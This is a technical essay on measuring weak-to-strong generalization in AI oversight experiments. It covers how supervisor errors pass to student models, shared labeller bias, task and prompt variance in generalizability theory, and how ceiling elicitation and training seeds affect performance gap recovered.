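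Agreement on mistakes doesn't measure copying exactly, because some questions are hard for both student and supervisor, and two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question are always the same. The ceiling model wasn't trained on the supervisor's labels, so it shows how much agreement occurs without copying. If it gives the supervisor's answer on 25 per cent of the supervisor's mistakes and the student does so on 60 per cent, the labels probably account for the 35-point difference. Experimenters already have the answers needed to calculate this.

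### Transmitted and filtered error

In some simple models, theorists can calculate exactly how much of a supervisor's error reaches the student. Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give an example in which the models predict a number *y* with a variance of 1. One of the student's features is *y* itself. The supervisor has only a noisy copy of it, with 60 per cent of the copy's variance coming from *y* and 40 per cent from random noise. The supervisor's best prediction is then

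$$0.6\,y + 0.49\,\zeta$$

where ζ is the noise, scaled to have a variance of 1. The difference from the true value is −0.4*y* + 0.49ζ, so the mean squared error is 0.16 + 0.24 = 0.40.

The student has access to *y*, so it learns to predict only 60 per cent of the true value, as the supervisor does, and this accounts for the 0.16 of squared error. None of its features corresponds to ζ, so it does not reproduce the other 0.24 on new examples. The ceiling model makes almost no errors, so the PGR for squared error is (0.40 − 0.16)/0.40 = 0.6.

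The student in this example also has many irrelevant features, which let it fit the supervisor's training labels almost perfectly, including the noise. Its error on new examples is still 0.16. A student can therefore memorise its supervisor's mistakes without repeating them on new examples, as long as the features it uses to memorise them don't affect its predictions there.

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, extend this split to any supervisor. Their student is a linear model that minimises squared error on a fixed set of features. They divide the supervisor's error into a transmitted part T, which the student's features can express, and a filtered part F, which they can't. If A is the error the student would make even with correct labels, then

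$$\text{supervisor's error} = T + F \qquad\qquad \text{student's error} = A + T$$

Let T be the share of test examples on which the student copies a supervisor error, F the share on which it corrects one, and A the share on which it is wrong where the supervisor was right. The student beats its supervisor only when F is larger than A. If we also treat A as the ceiling model's error rate, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is (F − A)/(T + F − A).

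In one of Li and Cai's examples, the supervisors' average error is 5 and A is 2 in both of the situations compared. If 4 of the 5 points are filtered out, the student's error is 2 + 1 = 3 and the PGR is 0.67. If only 1 point is filtered out, the student's error is 2 + 4 = 6 and the PGR is −0.33. Li and Cai prove that knowing exactly how large the supervisors' errors are and how they correlate is generally not enough to predict which of these will happen. Depending on the student's features, its error could be anywhere from A to A plus the supervisor's whole error.

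The same problem arises when experimenters combine supervisors. Suppose two supervisors have unrelated errors. Supervisor 1 has a transmitted error of 1 and a filtered error of 9, while supervisor 2 has a transmitted error of 4 and no filtered error. Supervisor 1 produces the better student, even though its total error is 10 and supervisor 2's is only 4. The usual method, which weights each supervisor by the inverse of its total error, gives supervisor 1 a weight of 0.29 and adds 2.1 to the student's error. The best weight is 0.8, which adds 0.8. Li and Cai prove that the ratio of the first amount to the second can be arbitrarily large.

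This split requires ordinary least squares. Many training methods also shrink a model's predictions towards zero, and a supervisor's error can then cancel the error from shrinkage. If the right answer is 1 and training shrinks each prediction to half its label, a student trained on the correct label predicts 0.5, while a student whose supervisor wrongly gives the label as 2 predicts 1, the right answer. This is one way PGR can exceed 1.

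Li and Cai tested their theory only on synthetic data. In their constructed set of supervisors, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when the errors had no particular direction and 0.34 when they were structured. They leave open how often accuracy fails to predict a supervisor's value in practice. Their exact formulas also may not hold for fine-tuning a whole language model, which is not a linear procedure. Still, Burns and colleagues' six sets of labels show that equally accurate labels can lead to very different students in real models too.

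### How similar the supervisor should be

If students filter out errors that their own features can't express, a supervisor that relies on different features should be a better teacher. Dong and colleagues work this out for supervisors that learned from a small set of noisy labels. The noise gives the supervisor's predictions some variance, part of which the student inherits. If the supervisor uses $d_w$ features, the student uses $d_s$, their overlap is $d_{sw}$ and the supervisor provides N labels, the inherited share is

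$$\frac{d_{sw} + \frac{d_s}{N}\,(d_w - d_{sw})}{d_w}$$

The student inherits all the variance in the features it shares with the supervisor, however many labels it gets. It inherits less of the variance in the supervisor's other features as the number of labels grows. In Dong and colleagues' simulations, the supervisor had 200 features and the student 100. With 10 shared features, the formula gives an inherited share of 15 per cent for 1,000 labels and 6 per cent for 10,000. With 90 shared features, the share falls only from 51 to 46 per cent.

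In one illustration, a supervisor recognises makes of car by body shape and a student recognises them by logo. The supervisor's mistakes about body shape are almost unrelated to the logos, so they act as random noise for the student. The supervisor would repeat these mistakes if it labelled the same cars again, so checking its consistency would not show that they are harmless.

Dong and colleagues found a similar pattern when models estimated people's ages from photographs. They used five image models of different sizes as supervisors and one model as the student. PGR tended to be higher when the supervisor's features overlapped less with the student's. It also rose when they added random noise to the training labels, even though the noise doesn't make the student better. By their formula, noise increases the student's variance, but by less than it increases the supervisor's. A high PGR can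 therefore mean that the supervisor had a lot of error that was easy to remove.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measures similarity between language models with chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement, which is based on how much two models' mistakes overlap beyond what chance would produce. Goel and colleagues found that complementary knowledge between the supervisor and student is crucial to weak-to-strong gains. Dong and colleagues describe this result as a strong negative correlation between similarity and weak-to-strong performance. Goel and colleagues also found that language models acting as judges give higher scores to models similar to themselves, so similarity can distort evaluation as well as training.

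Xue and colleagues' results seem to suggest the opposite. In their theory, the harm comes from whatever the student could learn but the supervisor can't, so a supervisor should cover as much of the student's knowledge as possible. They estimated the size of this difference from the models' internal representations, without using correct labels, and found that it correlated strongly with the student's error across 150 small supervisors on chemistry tasks and 50 supervisors on language tasks.

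Dong and colleagues assume that both models have good enough features for the task and that the supervisor errs because of noise in the few labels it learned from. In Xue and colleagues' theory, the supervisor errs because it lacks a feature the task needs. Dong and colleagues expect the mechanism to change when this second kind of error dominates, and in their simulations with very little noise, the student could fail to beat its supervisor. The best supervisor would probably know everything relevant to the task and make its remaining mistakes for reasons the student doesn't share. Similarity alone can't identify such a supervisor, because a single measure combines shared knowledge with shared mistakes.

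### Errors that every supervisor makes

The variance model for students' scores has a counterpart for the labels themselves. When supervisor *w* scores answer *i* for the *r*th time, the label is

$$X_{iwr} = t_i + b_i + \nu_w + \nu_{iw} + e_{iwr}$$

Here $t_i$ is the correct score, $\nu_w$ is the supervisor's severity and $e_{iwr}$ is noise. The supervisor-by-item term $\nu_{iw}$ is the supervisor's own bias on that answer, and $b_i$ is a bias that all the supervisors share. For example, one supervisor may overrate answers with formulas, while all overrate long answers.

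| Error | Does the same supervisor repeat it? | Do other supervisors make it? | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | No | No | More labels |
| Supervisor-by-item bias | Yes | No | More supervisors |
| Shared bias | Yes | Yes | Correct labels, or a different kind of supervisor |

A G-study can estimate the noise if each supervisor labels the answers at least twice, and it can estimate the supervisor-by-item bias if several supervisors label the same answers. Like the Rasch model, it can't separate $t_i$ from the shared bias $b_i$, so that bias counts as real differences between the answers and makes the labels seem more reliable.

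Reliability does not guarantee validity, which is whether a measurement captures the right thing. Suppose the correct scores have a variance of 4, the shared bias 2, the supervisor-by-item bias 1 and the noise 1, and all are uncorrelated. For ranking the answers, one supervisor has an apparent reliability of (4 + 2)/8 = 0.75, but its squared correlation with the correct scores, a simple measure of validity, is only 4/8 = 0.50. Averaging over ten supervisors raises the reliability to 0.97 and the squared correlation to 0.65, which cannot exceed 0.67 however many supervisors are added. With one supervisor, removing the shared bias would lower the reliability from 0.75 to 0.67 but raise the squared correlation from 0.50 to 0.67.

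The student trained by the ten supervisors would learn from labels nearly free of noise and individual bias. It would still copy as much of the supervisors' shared bias as its features can express, and the cleaner labels might even make that bias easier to learn.

Li and Cai prove that without correct labels, no amount of unlabelled data lets anyone do better than guess which student will outperform its supervisor. If you change the correct answers and change every supervisor's error by the opposite amount, all the supervisors' labels stay the same. Disagreements between supervisors therefore show how their errors differ, but not the error they share. For example, each supervisor can give the same labels in two hypothetical worlds with different correct answers, and its student then makes the same predictions in both. Training a student on supervisor 1's labels increases the squared error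 by 1 in one world and reduces it by 3 in the other. For supervisor 2, the results are reversed.

Statistical methods that estimate each supervisor's accuracy from how often it agrees with the others assume that supervisors' errors are independent once the right answer is known. Shared bias breaks that assumption. If three supervisors overrate long answers and a fourth doesn't, the fourth could easily get the lowest accuracy estimate.

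A fairly small number of correct labels can be enough to choose between supervisors. According to Li and Cai, the number needed depends on how many supervisors there are, not on how many features the student has. In their simulations, the task was to decide which students would outperform their supervisors, with at most a 10 per cent chance of making any mistake. This took 175 correct labels for 2 unrelated comparisons and 749 for 256.

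Random checks can miss rare problems. If a bias affects only 1 per cent of questions, 100 randomly chosen questions have a 37 per cent chance of including no affected questions. A targeted check is more efficient if someone already suspects a pattern, such as a bias related to question length. With correct labels for 100 long and 100 short questions, if the supervisor's accuracy were 90 per cent on one group and 80 per cent on the other, the difference would be twice its standard error.

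Another option is to add a supervisor of a different kind, so that a bias the others share shows up as disagreement. In Sachdeva and Boudol's hate speech study, for example, only the comparison with human ratings exposed the bias that the nine language models shared. Disagreement shows where correct labels would be most useful, though not who is right. The method fails if the new supervisor has the same bias, which is quite possible when language models have learned from human writing.

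Shared bias is just as hard to see in the variance components of students' scores. It lowers the scores of all students on the affected tasks, whichever supervisor they had, so it becomes part of the overall mean or the task effect. If some students copy it more readily than others, this appears as a difference between students. The components for supervisors and their interactions may be close to zero, which could look like evidence that the choice of supervisor doesn't matter.

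If the answer key is right, the students' low scores would warn experimenters that the students had copied their supervisors' errors. In reward modelling, however, the answer key consists of human preferences. If the people who made those choices preferred longer replies regardless of quality, a student that learned this preference from its supervisor would score higher, and the PGR would count the shared bias as recovered capability.

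## How much results depend on the task

Results differ between tasks for reasons besides the bias that all supervisors share. "Task variance" can mean that some tasks are harder for every model, that some students or training methods do well only on certain tasks, or that the questions in a test are only a sample. Only some of these differences affect which student ranks first.

### Difficulty, interaction and item sampling

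In this invented example, two training methods produce students that take the same three tests. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 80 | 60 | 70 | 70 |
| Method B | 84 | 64 | 59 | 69 |

Task 2 is 20 points harder than Task 1 for both methods. This lowers the scores but doesn't affect the ranking, because Method B leads by 4 points on both tasks. On Task 3, Method A leads by 11 points. This interaction between method and task does affect the ranking. A has the higher average, but B would have had it if the experimenters had left out Task 3.

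The choice of questions can affect the ranking too. If each test has 500 questions and the two students answer different ones, the difference between their scores on Task 1 has a standard error of about 2.4 points, so B's 4-point lead could be due to chance. With 8,000 questions, the standard error falls to 0.6 points. That would be enough to tell which method is better on Task 1, but not to detect B's weakness on tasks like Task 3.

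With $n_t$ tasks and $n_i$ questions per task, the part of the relative error variance that comes from tasks and questions is

$$\frac{\sigma^2(ot)}{n_t} + \frac{\sigma^2(oi)}{n_t n_i}$$

Here $\sigma^2(ot)$ is the variance of the student-by-task interaction, and $\sigma^2(oi)$ is the variance from students doing unexpectedly well or badly on particular questions. The absolute error variance also includes $\sigma^2(t)/n_t$ for task difficulty and $\sigma^2(i)/(n_t n_i)$ for question difficulty. If all students answer the same questions, difficulty therefore affects only absolute scores.

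Suppose $\sigma^2(ot)$ is 16 and $\sigma^2(oi)$ is 1,000, in squared percentage points. One task with 500 questions gives an error variance of 16 + 2 = 18. Using 5,000 questions from the same task reduces it only to 16.2, but spreading the original 500 over five tasks reduces it to 5.2.

Difficulty can change a ranking if the models take different tests. In Gringras's safety study, Gemini 3 Pro had the highest overall score without a scaffold, at 89.6 per cent, and Claude Opus 4.6 came second with 85.2. But Gemini had no valid results on the sycophancy benchmark, which tests whether a model resists agreeing with a user's opinion. That benchmark was by far the hardest of the four, with an average score of 34 per cent. The published figures imply that Opus scored above 90 per cent on the other three, so it would have ranked first on the benchmarks that both models took.

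PGR removes the effect of task difficulty only if a hard task lowers the supervisor, student and ceiling scores by the same amount. Even then, every student may recover more of the gap on some tasks than on others, which is a task effect on PGR itself.

### Opposite trends on language tasks and chess

In the first weak-to-strong experiments, in 2023, Burns and colleagues found that the effect of student size on PGR depended strongly on the task. PGR rose with student size on language tasks but fell with it on chess puzzles.

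This contrast also appears in the raw accuracies, though the division in PGR exaggerates it. On chess, the students' accuracy levelled off as they grew larger relative to their supervisor, while the ceiling kept rising, so PGR fell. On language tasks, accuracy improved with student size.

The best training method also differed by task. The confidence loss worked best on language tasks, and bootstrapping worked best on chess. In bootstrapping, the supervisor trains a slightly larger model, which then labels data for a still larger one. Using two intermediate models raised PGR on chess substantially, especially for the larger students, but preliminary tests found only small gains on language tasks and none in reward modelling. The best method for reward modelling was to train the student first to predict the text of the chatbot's replies, without using the human preferences.

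The subject matter may not be the only cause of these differences, because the training procedure also varied by task. Students went through the language data twice, with early stopping based on the supervisor's labels, and through the chess data five times, with no early stopping. The language labels were probabilities, while each chess label was a single move. An experiment would have to hold these choices constant to attribute the interaction to the task alone.

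A median over tasks hides interactions of this kind. Readers can see the reversal on chess only because Burns and colleagues reported it separately. If they had pooled chess with the 22 language tasks, it would barely have moved the median. There could be similar reversals among the language tasks. Suppose a smaller student has PGRs of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.7 on five tasks, and a larger student has 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1 on the same tasks. PGR falls on the last two tasks, from 0.4 to 0.2 and from 0.7 to 0.1, but the median rises from 0.3 (the third task) to 0.4 (the first task), which looks like a modest benefit from size.

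Burns and colleagues plotted the accuracy on each language dataset but, for confidentiality, replaced the dataset names with numbers in random order. Readers can see that results differ between datasets, but not which kinds of question favour larger students.

### The size of the interaction in AI evaluations

Gringras calculated a generalizability coefficient of 0.251 (interval 0.000 to 0.879) from only the five models that had valid results on all four benchmarks. The model-by-benchmark interaction made up about 59 per cent of the random variance.

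That percentage must leave out the general difficulty of the benchmarks. In Gringras's separate analysis of individual answers, the benchmark accounted for 15.1 per cent of the variance and the model-by-benchmark interaction for only 1.9 per cent. The interaction looks small because benchmark difficulty and differences between single answers make up most of the total. But difficulty cancels out when models are compared on the same benchmarks, and averaging over hundreds of answers removes most of the variation between answers. The remaining variation is largely the interaction, which can still change the models' ranking.

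The coefficient also depends heavily on one benchmark, sycophancy, and rises to 0.58 without it. An analysis that includes the sixth model gives 0.37. All these estimates have intervals that start at zero, because five or six models are too few to estimate how much models differ in general.

The size of an interaction also depends on what researchers measure. *TabReliBench* (2026) compares models that make predictions from tables of data. The models tended to be accurate or inaccurate on the same datasets, but the interaction between model and dataset was larger for calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches its results. Likewise, the student-by-task interaction in an oversight experiment could be small for accuracy and large for PGR.

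*ReasonBENCH* (2025) compares this kind of variation with variation between repeated runs of the same system on reasoning tests. The largest identified sources of variance were item difficulty and the interactions of systems with benchmarks and items. Differences between whole runs accounted for about 1 per cent, but about a quarter of the variance was unexplained, and that would include changes in single answers between runs. The runs repeated tests on finished systems, so they don't show how much a student would change if researchers trained it again.

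### When more tasks stop helping

Adding tasks improves a ranking only if differences between tasks cause much of the error. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed almost 30,000 attempts at tasks from nine agent benchmarks, which test AI systems on multi-step work such as repairing software or changing airline bookings. The data covered 54 model configurations and 13 scaffolds.

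Tasks differed far more than models did. On the log-odds scale, task difficulty within a benchmark had a standard deviation of 2.41, compared with 0.78 for models and 0.88 for the interaction between models and tasks. On several benchmarks, the dependability of absolute scores stayed near zero even when adding tasks made rankings more reliable.

For ranking models rather than combinations of model and scaffold, adding unlimited similar tasks would raise the generalizability coefficient by at most 0.097 on any of the nine benchmarks. On Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, the coefficient would rise only from 0.148 to 0.153. More tasks average out a model's luck with particular tasks, but not the advantage it gets from a particular scaffold.

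Different benchmarks help more if the goal is a ranking across many kinds of work. For the same total number of tasks, using nine benchmarks instead of one raises the projected coefficient from about 0.44 to 0.75. The estimated variance components explain why. With one scaffold, unlimited tasks and $n_b$ benchmarks, the coefficient cannot exceed

$$\frac{0.608}{0.608 + 0.130 + (0.270 + 0.303)/n_b}$$

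The variance between models is 0.608, and the model-by-scaffold interaction is 0.130. Only the last two numbers, the model-by-benchmark interaction and the three-way interaction, shrink as the number of benchmarks grows. The limit is about 0.46 for one benchmark and 0.76 for nine.

These projections are rough because 11 of the 13 scaffolds appeared on only one benchmark, which makes it hard to separate the effect of a benchmark from the effect of its scaffold.

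### The way a question is asked

Results on the same subject can also change with how researchers ask about it. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, asked eight models about 15 outcomes, such as shutdown or the loss of memory between conversations. Each model answered through five instruments, including forced choices between two outcomes and requests for an exchange rate between them. The object of measurement was a model's profile of preferences across the outcomes.

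About 87.6 per cent of the variance that distinguished one model's profile from another's changed with the instrument. Some of this is estimation noise, because the same calculation gave 28 per cent on average in simulated data with no instrument effect. The generalizability coefficient was 0.348. Doubling the five repeats would raise it only to 0.378, while doubling the five instruments would raise it to 0.516. Hung estimates that reaching 0.80 would take about 38 instruments.

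The estimate of 38 assumes that new instruments would differ as much as the existing five do on average. But two of the five gave almost identical results, with a correlation of 0.99, and another two had a correlation of 0.86. Thirty-eight variations on the same few formats would therefore be less informative than the estimate suggests. Hung also left out three of the eight models because they gave too few usable answers, so the figures describe only the other five models.

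The coefficient for all 15 outcomes together also does not show how much individual outcomes differ. The coefficient was 0.894 for the question of whether a model would keep or lose human oversight, but zero for the question about deleting a model's weights.

*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) reports an even more extreme case for probes, which are simple classifiers that read information from a model's internal activity. The generalizability coefficient for comparing models was 0.018 with one prompt template and one sample of items. Unlimited items would raise it to 0.021, and unlimited templates would raise it to 0.541.

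Weak-to-strong experiments usually use a single question format. Burns and colleagues converted all 22 language datasets to yes-or-no questions, so their results might not apply to open-ended versions. Gringras found that changing the same sycophancy questions from multiple-choice to open-ended raised the average score by 19.6 points and changed which model ranked first, though the scoring method also differed between formats.

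### Hand-picked benchmarks

Treating tasks as a random facet is questionable, because nobody draws benchmarks at random. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) defines them as combinations of datasets and metrics "typically chosen by a community of researchers". Oversight experimenters also need tasks with known answers and a clear gap between supervisor and ceiling. Burns and colleagues tuned their methods on eight of their 22 language datasets, which could favour those eight. A coefficient that treats such tasks as a random sample may be too high or too low.

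The usual reply is to treat the tasks as fixed. The student-by-task interaction then counts as a real difference between students, because the claim concerns only their average on these tasks. The variance between students becomes

$$\sigma^2(o) + \frac{\sigma^2(ot)}{n_t}$$

and the interaction drops out of the error. Gringras's published results imply a model component of about 0.0007 and a model-by-benchmark component of about 0.007. If the four benchmarks are fixed, the coefficient rises from 0.25 to about 0.88.

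The higher figure concerns only which of these models does best on average across these four benchmarks. Someone deciding whether to deploy a model presumably cares about safety in situations the benchmarks don't cover, so the lower figure is more relevant to that decision.

Hardy and colleagues take a middle position. They treat their benchmarks as a sample from the agent evaluations that researchers currently build, and warn that these evaluations may not represent real-world use. Their model estimates had an average rank correlation of 0.79 with four benchmarks from outside the analysis, compared with 0.46 for a simple mean of benchmark scores. This is encouraging, but each comparison had only 6 to 20 models, and none of the four differences was clearly distinguishable from zero.

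Evidence is mixed on how much the choice of benchmarks matters. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the "benchmark lottery" hypothesis that small changes in the choice of tasks can substantially change how methods rank. But *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated the overall rate of AI progress from 100 random selections of its data, and the median was 0.54 capability units a year, almost the same as its main estimate of 0.55. Both could be right, because a trend across many models can be stable even if the ranking of two similar methods is not. Also, random selections from one dataset can't show what a different dataset would have given.

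Researchers can test how much their assumption matters by resampling the tasks in more than one way. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) does this for SWE-bench, a coding benchmark whose tasks come from several software repositories. Keeping the mix of repositories fixed made little difference to the results, but allowing for effects shared by tasks from the same repository could change the models' ranking. The same check would suit the 22 language datasets, which are not fully separate choices because four come from ETHICS, a single collection of moral judgements.

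### Implications for weak-to-strong training

None of these decompositions measures weak-to-strong training. Their formulas still apply, so a longer test can't make up for having only one task, and a claim about students in general needs several different kinds of task. The sizes of the components don't carry over, because the task in a weak-to-strong experiment determines the training data and the quality of the supervisor's labels as well as measuring the finished model. This could make the interaction larger. Students from one model family might have similar strengths, which would make it smaller, but their overall abilities might also be similar, so the generalizability coefficient could still be low.

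*Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2026) divides the variance in reinforcement-learning agents' performance into parts due to the task, the configuration, the training seed and the test episode. On tasks with continuous actions, differences between tasks accounted for about 75 per cent of the variance for one group of methods and 24 to 45 per cent for another. The pattern reversed on tasks with discrete actions. The paper also warns that a method that always fails varies little between seeds. Similarly, a student with a PGR near zero on every task would look very consistent.

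Lang and colleagues' six PGRs for Qwen-14B, from three datasets and two supervisors, allow a rough estimate of how much PGR depends on the task in weak-to-strong training. The method of mean squares gives a task component of about 297 squared percentage points, a slightly negative supervisor component and a residual of about 35, so the task accounts for roughly 90 per cent of the estimated variance. Six values are far too few for a reliable estimate, and with only one student the calculation can't distinguish tasks that allow high recovery in general from tasks that suit Qwen-14B.

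## Separating the student's ability from chance and elicitation

To find out whether a task allows high recovery in general or just suits one model, experimenters would have to compare several students. They would need a measure of what each student can do, and PGR uses the strong ceiling for this. The ceiling is the score of one copy of the model. Experimenters usually train that copy once, on correct labels, with one recipe, which includes the learning rate, the loss, the number of passes through the data and the stopping rule. Shi and colleagues take a score close to the ceiling as a sign that training has brought out the strong model's "full potential", but a better recipe could have given a higher ceiling.

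### Ceilings that are too low

In the earlier invented example, the supervisor scores 60 per cent, the student 70 and the ceiling model 80, so the PGR is 0.5. If the experimenters choose a poor learning rate for the ceiling model and it scores only 75, the PGR rises to 10/15, or 0.67, even though the student has not changed. Every PGR that uses this supervisor and ceiling rises by the same factor, 20/15, so the ranking of training methods for one student stays the same. A comparison between two strong models can be wrong, because the PGR is inflated more for the model whose ceiling is tuned worse.

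The method used to elicit a model's ability can greatly affect its measured performance. When Burns and colleagues fine-tuned strong models on correct labels, the models averaged 82 per cent on a subset of the language tasks. Linear probes, which leave the model unchanged, averaged 72 per cent with correct labels. For the largest models, a prompt with five correctly labelled examples worked about as well as fine-tuning on many tasks, while most smaller models did poorly without fine-tuning.

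A student can also score above its ceiling. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026), a study of reward models, reports a training method whose students beat the ceiling by 0.11 points on average when the test data resembled the training data. On new kinds of data, the same students fell 5.45 points short of a ceiling model trained on correct labels for that data. Weak supervision probably explains little of that shortfall, because models trained on correct labels for the original data fell 5.22 points short of the same ceiling.

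The supervisor may even correctly answer questions that the ceiling model gets wrong. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel and colleagues averaged results over 15 tasks and 12 pairs of models. The supervisors scored 79.2 per cent, the students 82.5 and the ceiling models 86.3, which gives a PGR of 0.46. But at least one of the supervisor and the ceiling model was right on 89.2 per cent of the questions. With that figure as the ceiling, the PGR falls to 0.33.

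Students correctly answered 42 per cent of the questions that the supervisor got right and the ceiling model got wrong. Goel and colleagues attribute this to knowledge that students gained from their supervisors. Some of it could be chance, because a ceiling model retrained with a different seed would probably also get some of these questions right. Retraining the ceiling model would show how many.

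### Ability and elicitation

Two students' scores can differ for at least four reasons, and each requires a different comparison.

| Source of the difference | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Ability | Compare students' averages over many supervisors and tasks |
| Elicitation | Train the same model on the same labels with different recipes |
| Training run | Repeat one recipe with different seeds |
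| Re-evaluation | Test one trained model several times |

In generalizability theory, a student's ability is an average over the acceptable supervisors and tasks. Burns and colleagues want the ceiling to capture everything the model knows, which is closer to a maximum, the best score any recipe could bring out. Because nobody can try every recipe, the best ceiling so far is a lower bound on that maximum, apart from measurement error.

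Burns and colleagues' early-stopping results show how much elicitation can affect PGR when the model and the labels stay the same. On language tasks, stopping when the student scored best against the correct answers raised PGR by 15 percentage points compared with training to the end, and by 10 points compared with using the supervisor's labels to decide when to stop. On reward modelling, the gain over training to the end was about 5 points. Many students could evidently do better than they did at the end of training.

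Stopping at the best test score exaggerates the gain a little, as Burns and colleagues acknowledge, because the highest of several noisy scores is usually too high. Suppose ten saved copies of a student are equally good and their scores have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1 point. The best one will score about 1.5 points too high on average, which adds 0.08 to the PGR if the gap is 20 points. Choosing the copy on one set of questions and scoring it on another removes this bias. The same precaution applies to choosing the best of several ceiling recipes.

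A new training method can raise the ceiling as well as the student's score. The best method for reward modelling, training first on the text of the chatbot's replies, also helped models trained on correct labels, so Burns and colleagues gave the ceiling model the same extra step. PGR still rose by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points. With the old ceiling, PGR would also have included improvement unrelated to weak supervision. Combining the extra step with using correct labels to decide when to stop training brought PGR to between 30 and 40 per cent, compared with about 10 per cent for plain training. Much of the low recovery in reward modelling was therefore a problem of elicitation, though part of the remedy requires correct labels.

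Burns and colleagues also looked for knowledge that the students' answers didn't show. They fine-tuned strong students on weak labels, then used correct labels to train linear probes on the students' internal activity. The probes averaged 78 per cent accuracy, compared with 72 per cent for probes on the original models, and were noticeably more accurate than the students' own answers. Weak supervision had made the right answers easier to read from the internal activity, even though the students did not always give them.

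### Retraining and re-evaluation

To separate variation between training runs from variation between evaluations, experimenters can train the student several times on the same labels and test each trained model several times on the same questions. The evaluations are nested within the runs. The score of run *r* on evaluation *k* is

$$X_{rk} = \mu + \nu_r + e_{rk}$$

The variance between repeated tests of the same model estimates the evaluation variance, $\sigma^2(e)$. With $n_k$ tests per model, the variance between the models' averages estimates $\sigma^2(r) + \sigma^2(e)/n_k$, where $\sigma^2(r)$ is the variance between runs.

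Suppose three training runs are each tested three times, and the scores are 68, 70 and 72 for the first run; 71, 73 and 75 for the second; and 65, 67 and 69 for the third. The variance within each run is 4. The run averages of 70, 73 and 67 have a variance of 9, so the variance between runs is 9 − 4/3, or 7.7. The total variance for a single test of a single run is 11.7, about two thirds of which comes from training. With only one test per run, the experimenters could estimate the total variance but not how much comes from training and how much from testing.

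In fine-tuning, every run starts from the same pretrained model. The seed typically changes the order of the training examples and the starting values of any newly added weights. Scores can also fluctuate during a run, so *Signal and Noise* (2025) averages the scores of each run's last few saved copies before calculating the standard deviation between seeds.

Re-evaluating a model adds little if it only has to give a probability for "yes". It matters more when the model writes out an answer and chooses each word partly at random. Even without that randomness, answers can change. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested an untrained model twice on 200 mathematics problems, always choosing the most probable next word. On the second test, the model appeared to have learned to solve 6 problems and lost the ability to solve 9, mainly because the server processed requests in batches.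 In a separate check, sending requests one at a time reduced the number of changed results from 16 to 4.

Repeated tests on the same questions don't show how much the score would change with new questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* therefore separates the variance between questions from the variance between a model's answers to the same question. The nested design estimates only the variance between answers.

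### How much of the variation comes from training

The relative sizes of the variation from training and from evaluation differ greatly between studies. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) adapted a model to detect objects in images by training a "soft prompt", a set of numbers added to the model's input, while leaving the model unchanged. Retraining the prompt with new seeds gave standard deviations of 12 to 43 per cent of the average score, whereas re-evaluating one trained prompt gave at most 5 per cent. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), variation between training runs was about twice the 3.4-point sampling error of a 1,000-question test. But in *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026), re-evaluating fixed models on small sets of mathematics problems gave standard deviations of 0.2 to 1.2 points, and retraining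 gave only 0.3.

The choice of outcome also affects how much evaluation noise distorts the results. *Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026) used generalizability theory to analyse 60 training runs of small game-playing agents, half with memory and half without, each re-evaluated three times. Evaluation noise made up 16 per cent of the variance in success rates between runs with memory and 37 per cent between runs without. For a yes-or-no verdict on whether an agent with memory had acquired the task, the figure was 76 per cent, and re-evaluation changed the verdict for 8 of the 30 runs. A weak-to-strong paper that counts how many students "beat their supervisor" could have the same problem, because a small change in score near the threshold reverses the verdict.

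*Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (Chakma, Sakib and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect in identifying the mathematics problems that a model solved at most 10 per cent of the time. It measured the overlap between two sets of hard problems by dividing the number in both sets by the number in either. The overlap was 0.751 between models trained separately with different seeds, and 0.798 when one trained model was tested twice, with 32 answers per problem each time. If disagreement is one minus the overlap, retesting alone produced a disagreement of 0.202, about 81 per cent of the apparent disagreement of 0.249 between seeds. This doesn't mean that training contributed the other 19 per cent, because overlaps don't add up as variances do. The result also concerns only which problems count as hard, and average accuracy could be much more stable.

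Differences between repeated trials can be the largest source of variance even without retraining. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) had voice agents handle simulated customer-service and workplace calls. Differences between repeated calls in the same scenario made up 40 to 80 per cent of the variance on measures scored by AI judges, and 53 to 100 per cent on measures calculated by fixed rules. Differences between scenarios never accounted for more than 47 per cent. These shares are for single-call scores, so averaging over many calls would remove much of the variation between repeated calls.

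Differences between seeds can still reverse a conclusion. Xu, Yan and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on its own solutions to mathematics problems. One method kept solutions whose answers matched the model's majority vote, and another, STaR, kept those whose answers were correct. For each trained model, they divided the number of problems it lost the ability to solve by the number it gained. With the first seed, the majority-vote method looked better, at 0.55 compared with 0.70 for STaR. With two more seeds it looked worse, at 1.53 and 1.33 compared with 0.74 and 0.45 for STaR.

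The majority-vote method changed accuracy by +4.0, −2.8 and −1.0 points with the three seeds, whereas STaR raised it by 5.6 to 6.9 points every time. In a weak-to-strong experiment with a 20-point gap, the range from −2.8 to +4.0 would be a difference of 0.34 in PGR. Xu, Yan and colleagues recommend at least three seeds. Three are enough to show that a method is unstable, but they give only a rough estimate of the variance. The ceiling model needs several runs too, because a ceiling run that scores low by chance raises the PGR of every student compared with it.

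### One ability scale for all three models

Even with perfectly measured scores, PGR depends on how hard the test is. Item response theory, the family of test-scoring models that includes the Rasch model for raters, can separate a model's ability from the difficulty of the questions. In the two-parameter version, the probability that model *m* answers question *i* correctly is

$$P_{mi} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_i(\theta_m-b_i)}}$$

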